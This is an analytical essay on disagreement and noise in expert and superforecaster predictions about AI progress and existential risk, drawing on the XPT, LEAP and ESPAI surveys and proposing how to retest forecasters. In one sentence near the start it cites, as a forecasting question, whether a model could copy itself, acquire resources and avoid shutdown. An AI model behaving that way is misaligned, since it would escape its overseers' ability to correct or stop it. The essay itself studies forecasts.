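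Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

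The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

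A disagreement about timing could also explain why the XPT gap shrinks from 200-fold to 8-fold for later dates. If two people expect the same disaster but disagree about how soon it will happen, the ratio between their forecasts will be largest for the earliest dates. If so, much of the pattern reflects a real difference in beliefs about how fast the world changes. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and trusted long theoretical arguments more.

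*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than moral values. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about AI safety may raise concern, or concerned people may be more likely to learn about it. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against ignorance being the main cause of disagreement, at least among people willing to spend weeks on the subject.

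Most of this disagreement survived two months of discussion, so occasion noise can't explain it. The disagreement can still do harm, because a government that asked one typical person from each group in 2023 would have received two answers that differed by a factor of about 170. If the government wanted a single best estimate, that difference would be stable pattern noise or level noise, and the obvious remedy would be to find out which group was right.

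### Which forecasters were more accurate

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, covering AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Among the experts, accuracy on these questions had no meaningful relationship to estimates of long-run risk, so the results can't show which group is wrong about long-run risk.

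The test may have had little chance of showing who was right about extinction by 2100. Karger had already noticed that people who disagreed about extinction made similar short-run forecasts, and when two groups predict nearly the same thing, the outcome can't favor either one by much.

On the AI questions alone, experts did better than superforecasters. Across three benchmarks for language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. These results are some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Both groups' forecasts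 were too low, so they shared a large part of the error, and that part is bias rather than noise.

The scores show that some of the short-run disagreement was noise. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out. The same may be true of the extinction forecasts, but no one can check. People who need a number therefore have to choose whose forecasts to use. Rodriguez said that this choice greatly changed the conclusions of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a cost-benefit analysis of scientific research.

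### Uncertainty is not occasion noise

LEAP, the institute's recurring survey, measured something the XPT medians leave out, which is how unsure each forecaster was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report results from 339 experts in its first three surveys. When a question asked for a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that AI would assist in 2030, experts usually gave three figures: one they thought the result had a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's figures and then pooled the distributions. The variance of the pool has two parts:

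Total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. Their individual variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 225, the sum of the two. About 56% of it is each forecaster's own uncertainty and 44% is disagreement between them. For the real question, 53% was forecasters' own uncertainty and 47% was disagreement. Across all questions of this kind, the shares were 49% and 51%.

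The 49% and occasion noise are both variation within one person, but the 49% reflects how uncertain each forecaster is, as shown by the width of her range, while occasion noise is change in her answer from one occasion to another. A forecaster could give the same wide range every month and have no occasion noise, or give a very narrow range that moves from one day to the next. Any such movement would shift the forecaster's mean on the day of the survey, so it would end up mostly in the 51%, along with level and stable pattern differences.

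Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Two economists could easily disagree more than the typical economist and the typical computer scientist do.

The panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median estimate for 2040 was 60%. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. This question has no 49/51 split because a single probability already expresses a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event.

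For 2030 the median was 20%, and three quarters of the experts gave 50% or less. On the Brier score, where zero is perfect, an answer of 81% scores about 0.04 if the event happens and about 0.66 if it doesn't, while an answer of 30% scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A single outcome can't show that either answer was unreasonable, though, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

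### Public lists of P(doom)

Unlike most public lists of P(doom), the XPT and LEAP gave all their forecasters the same definitions. Karger found that earlier statements about AI risk covered outcomes from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, so the XPT used three pages to define an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

In a 2023 list, the blogger Scott Alexander wrongly presented a figure as the probability of extinction given by the average person working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Titotal traced the figure to a 2021 survey of 44 people, whose median answer was 30%. They had estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended, which could happen even if humanity survived.

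The forecasts also cover different periods. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002% for a catastrophe by 2070, while others give a figure for the whole century or no date at all. The people on such lists also select themselves, because those who devote their careers to AI risk tend to think it is high, and sceptics are often unwilling to give a number. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, would say only that extinction by AI was less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Even the XPT had some of this problem. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were serious.

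The spread in such a list therefore reflects wording effects and selection as well as real disagreement, and these can't be separated when each person gives only one number. The numbers may not even rank people correctly from most to least optimistic. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Her estimate was about 15%, five times the median of the AI experts in the XPT.

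## Whether forecasters give the same answer twice

Occasion noise is the hardest kind of noise to measure in AI forecasts, because the same person has to answer again after forgetting the first answer but before any relevant news arrives. Successive ESPAI rounds don't measure it, because most respondents differ from one round to the next. Grace and colleagues received answers from 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so at least 2,040 of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022.

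Even when the same people answer again, they may have changed their minds for good reasons. If the noise on each occasion is independent of the noise on the other, and of anything the forecaster learned in between, then:

Variance of the change = 2 × occasion noise² + variance of real updating

Both of a forecaster's answers contain occasion noise, so dividing the standard deviation of the changes by √2 gives an upper limit on the noise in a single answer. The noise equals that limit only if no forecaster had a reason to update. The limit can be too low if forecasters remember and repeat their first answers, because a repeated answer shows no change, however arbitrary it was the first time.

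### The same researchers three years later

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) went back to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. In 2019, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable HLMI forecasts that could be matched to their earlier ones. Each person got the same definition of HLMI and the same question format as before. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift this large could occur by chance in such a small group (p ≈ 0.10).

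Forecasts changed much more in one question format than in the other. Among the 27 people asked the fixed-probabilities question, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, or roughly 2063 and 2059, which is hardly any change (p = 0.86). Among the 22 asked the fixed-years question, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10% (p = 0.03). Someone whose views had stayed the same should have given a slightly higher probability in 2019, because the 40-year period ended three years later. The 14-year delay therefore seems to come mostly from these 22 people.

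None of this measures occasion noise directly. If one researcher changed their forecast from 2040 to 2080 and another changed theirs from 2080 to 2040, the group's forecast would stay the same.

In the same study, respondents again divided 100% among ESPAI's five long-run outcomes of HLMI. Zhang and colleagues scored the outcomes from −2 for "extremely bad" to +2 for "extremely good" and calculated an average score for each person. Among 68 people who answered in both years, the mean score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, but a steady mean can hide large changes in individual answers.

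The standard error of that change was 0.092. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.092 × √68, or 0.76. Individual answers typically changed by a large fraction of a point, even though the average barely changed. Dividing 0.76 by √2 gives an upper limit of about 0.54 for occasion noise.

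The same method gives a standard deviation of about 0.71 for the differences among these people in 2016, which is a variance of 0.50. Occasion noise could account for at most 0.29 of that variance, or 57% of the disagreement on this question. It would account for that much only if nobody truly changed their mind between 2016 and 2019, which is very unlikely for AI researchers. The real share is probably well below 57%, but how far below can't be determined from this study.

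### The same question nine months apart

LEAP provides a larger and more recent comparison. In the summer of 2025, it asked panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated an expected level from these probabilities. LEAP repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The target date was 2040 both times, so it didn't move between surveys as the end of "the next 40 years" would.

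The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Overall, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

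Those percentages are enough for a rough ceiling. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. On a standard bell curve, 15% of cases lie more than 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and 11% lie more than 1.23 below it. So:

- 1 − m = 1.04 × s
- 1 + m = 1.23 × s

Adding the two lines gives 2 = 2.27 × s, so s is about 0.88 and m is about 0.08. If all the movement were noise, occasion noise would be 0.88/√2, or about 0.62 levels. For comparison, the average expert and the average member of the public differed by 0.68 levels in 2025.

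The implied mean change of 0.08 matches neither the experts' 0.20 nor the superforecasters' 0.39, but it is very close to the public's 0.07. The institute says only that the percentages describe "participants". Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP began with about 1,400 members of the public. If the percentages include them, they would far outnumber the 264 others, and the 0.62 may mostly describe the public. It is also possible that the percentages cover only experts and superforecasters, and that the changes don't follow a bell curve. Many small rises and a few large falls could produce the reported figures.

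The ceiling doesn't depend much on the mean. If the same 26% of people move by more than a level, a bell curve centered on the experts' mean of 0.20 has a standard deviation of about 0.87 and gives a ceiling of 0.61. But if the percentages describe the public, experts could have been much steadier than this, or less steady.

Updating on new evidence must have inflated the figure. Nine months is a long time in AI, and new evidence arrived even while the second survey was open. When it began, the best AI model on a benchmark run by METR could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Two panelists in the same survey could therefore have based their answers on quite different evidence.

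News that moves everyone by the same amount changes only the mean, so it adds nothing to the 0.88. People inflate that figure when they react differently to the news or see different news. The 11% who fell by more than a level moved a long way against the general trend, so they are a natural place to look for noise, though some of them may have had good reasons, such as disappointment with how slowly companies were adopting AI.

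Remembering an earlier forecast can make panelists' answers more consistent. Few would remember an exact set of probabilities after nine months and dozens of other questions, but they may well have remembered their general position, especially as LEAP asks people to write down the reasons for each forecast. The number of experts completing the survey also fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and those who completed both may be more careful than those who dropped out.

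### Shorter gaps

A gap of weeks would leave less room for news. The closest thing to this is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute gave XPT participants between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the tournament. It repeated a question about whether the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year by 2100, a pace that would probably require transformative AI. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives these medians:

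| | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| Experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |

The superforecasters look very consistent, but fewer than half of those in the follow-up had answered the question in the tournament. The experts' drop could come entirely from the 48 people who hadn't. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on November 30, in the middle of the period, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy. Comparing the answers of the 44 people who responded both times would be more useful than comparing these medians. But many of them would have remembered their earlier answers, because the XPT participants had spent months defending their forecasts and had shown little willingness to revise them.

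Nobody appears to have published a proper short-interval retest of human forecasts about AI timelines or AI risk. LEAP may eventually supply one. Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat many of its questions and experiment with their wording and order. They had already tested the order of answer options and the default values shown on screen, and promised the results in a later report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* cover the two surveys after the repeat, but neither reports repeated questions or wording tests.

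Evidence from other kinds of judgment suggests that occasion noise in AI forecasts is unlikely to be zero. In *Noise*, software developers' two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. Those estimates were forecasts, but of hours of familiar work, and it's hard to know whether people would be more or less consistent about the end of the century. They might be less consistent because they have so little evidence, or more consistent because they discuss, defend and remember their P(doom).

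Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question again with no memory of its earlier answer. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting program called AuditForecast answered 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket five times each. The standard deviation of its probabilities for a question across runs averaged 4.1 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

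The program also estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favored or counted against an event. When the same consideration came up in several runs, its direction was consistent in 86% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 88% with the smaller model. In the other cases, it could raise the forecast in one run and lower it in another. People may do something similar when they reconsider a question from scratch, but these figures come from software forecasting near-term events, so they are little evidence of how large the effect is in people thinking about 2100.

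The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Weekly changes in these forecasts, like changes in human forecasts, reflect both noise and new information. Running every model twice on the same day would separate the two.

### How to run a retest

LEAP could allow for both memory and news by varying the gap between the two answers. It could randomly assign panelists to see a question again after one, three or six months, mixed in with new questions and without their earlier answers. News should accumulate as the gap grows, while occasion noise should stay about the same size. Suppose the changes had a variance of 0.50 after one month and 0.60 after three. If real updating adds variance at a steady rate, it adds 0.05 a month, so the variance at a gap of zero would be 0.45. Half of this, 0.225, would be the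 occasion variance of a single answer, which is a standard deviation of about 0.47 of a level.

Memory complicates the calculation because it is strongest at the shortest gaps, where it would make people look too consistent. Asking panelists whether they remembered their first answer, and whether they had learned anything relevant since, would help identify those least affected by memory or new information. Keeping the wording identical would also be wise. Rephrasing a question might make panelists less likely to recall their first answer, but a wording effect could then be mistaken for occasion noise.

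LEAP's panel is big enough to measure how much forecasters' answers change when they are asked the same question twice. With 264 people, the estimated standard deviation of the changes would usually be within about 9% of the true one if the changes roughly follow a bell curve. Repeating a question would also take little time, since LEAP's surveys contain five or six questions and take the median expert 44 minutes, or about eight minutes a question.

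### What averaging removes

Averaging divides independent noise by the square root of the number of answers. If occasion noise on LEAP's question is 0.62 of a level, averaging four people's answers reduces that part of the error to 0.31, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 0.06.

This makes the rise in LEAP's averages hard to explain as independent noise. The panel began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 repeat participants were experts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.88, the experts' average change has a standard error of at most 0.88/√204, or 0.06. Their average rose by 0.20, more than three times that.

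Asking one person again helps less than asking someone else, because the person's lasting views are in both answers. For n people who each answer k times, the variance of the average is:

Lasting differences²/n + occasion noise²/(n × k)

In the 2016 answers about HLMI's long-run effects, the total variance was 0.50, of which occasion noise was at most 0.29. At that maximum, lasting differences account for the other 0.21. Averaging two independent answers from one person would then reduce the variance to about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for averaging one answer from each of two people. Even an unlimited number of answers from one person would leave a variance of 0.21, about the same as averaging one answer each from two or three people. Asking the same person again would help less if occasion noise were lower. If it were only 0.05, a second answer would reduce the variance only to about 0.475.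 A second answer would also help less if the person remembered the first.

Asking more people does not reduce errors they all share. If exciting news made every panelist overconfident in the same week, even a large panel's average forecast would be overconfident.

Question wording also affects forecasts. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also questioned researchers who hadn't taken part in 2016, and the fixed-probabilities format again produced earlier dates than the fixed-years format. They describe the forecasts as 57% shorter, but the difference was 0.57 in natural logarithms, which makes them about 43% shorter. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. Averaging the two formats gives a date in between, which is more accurate than either only if the true date is near the middle.
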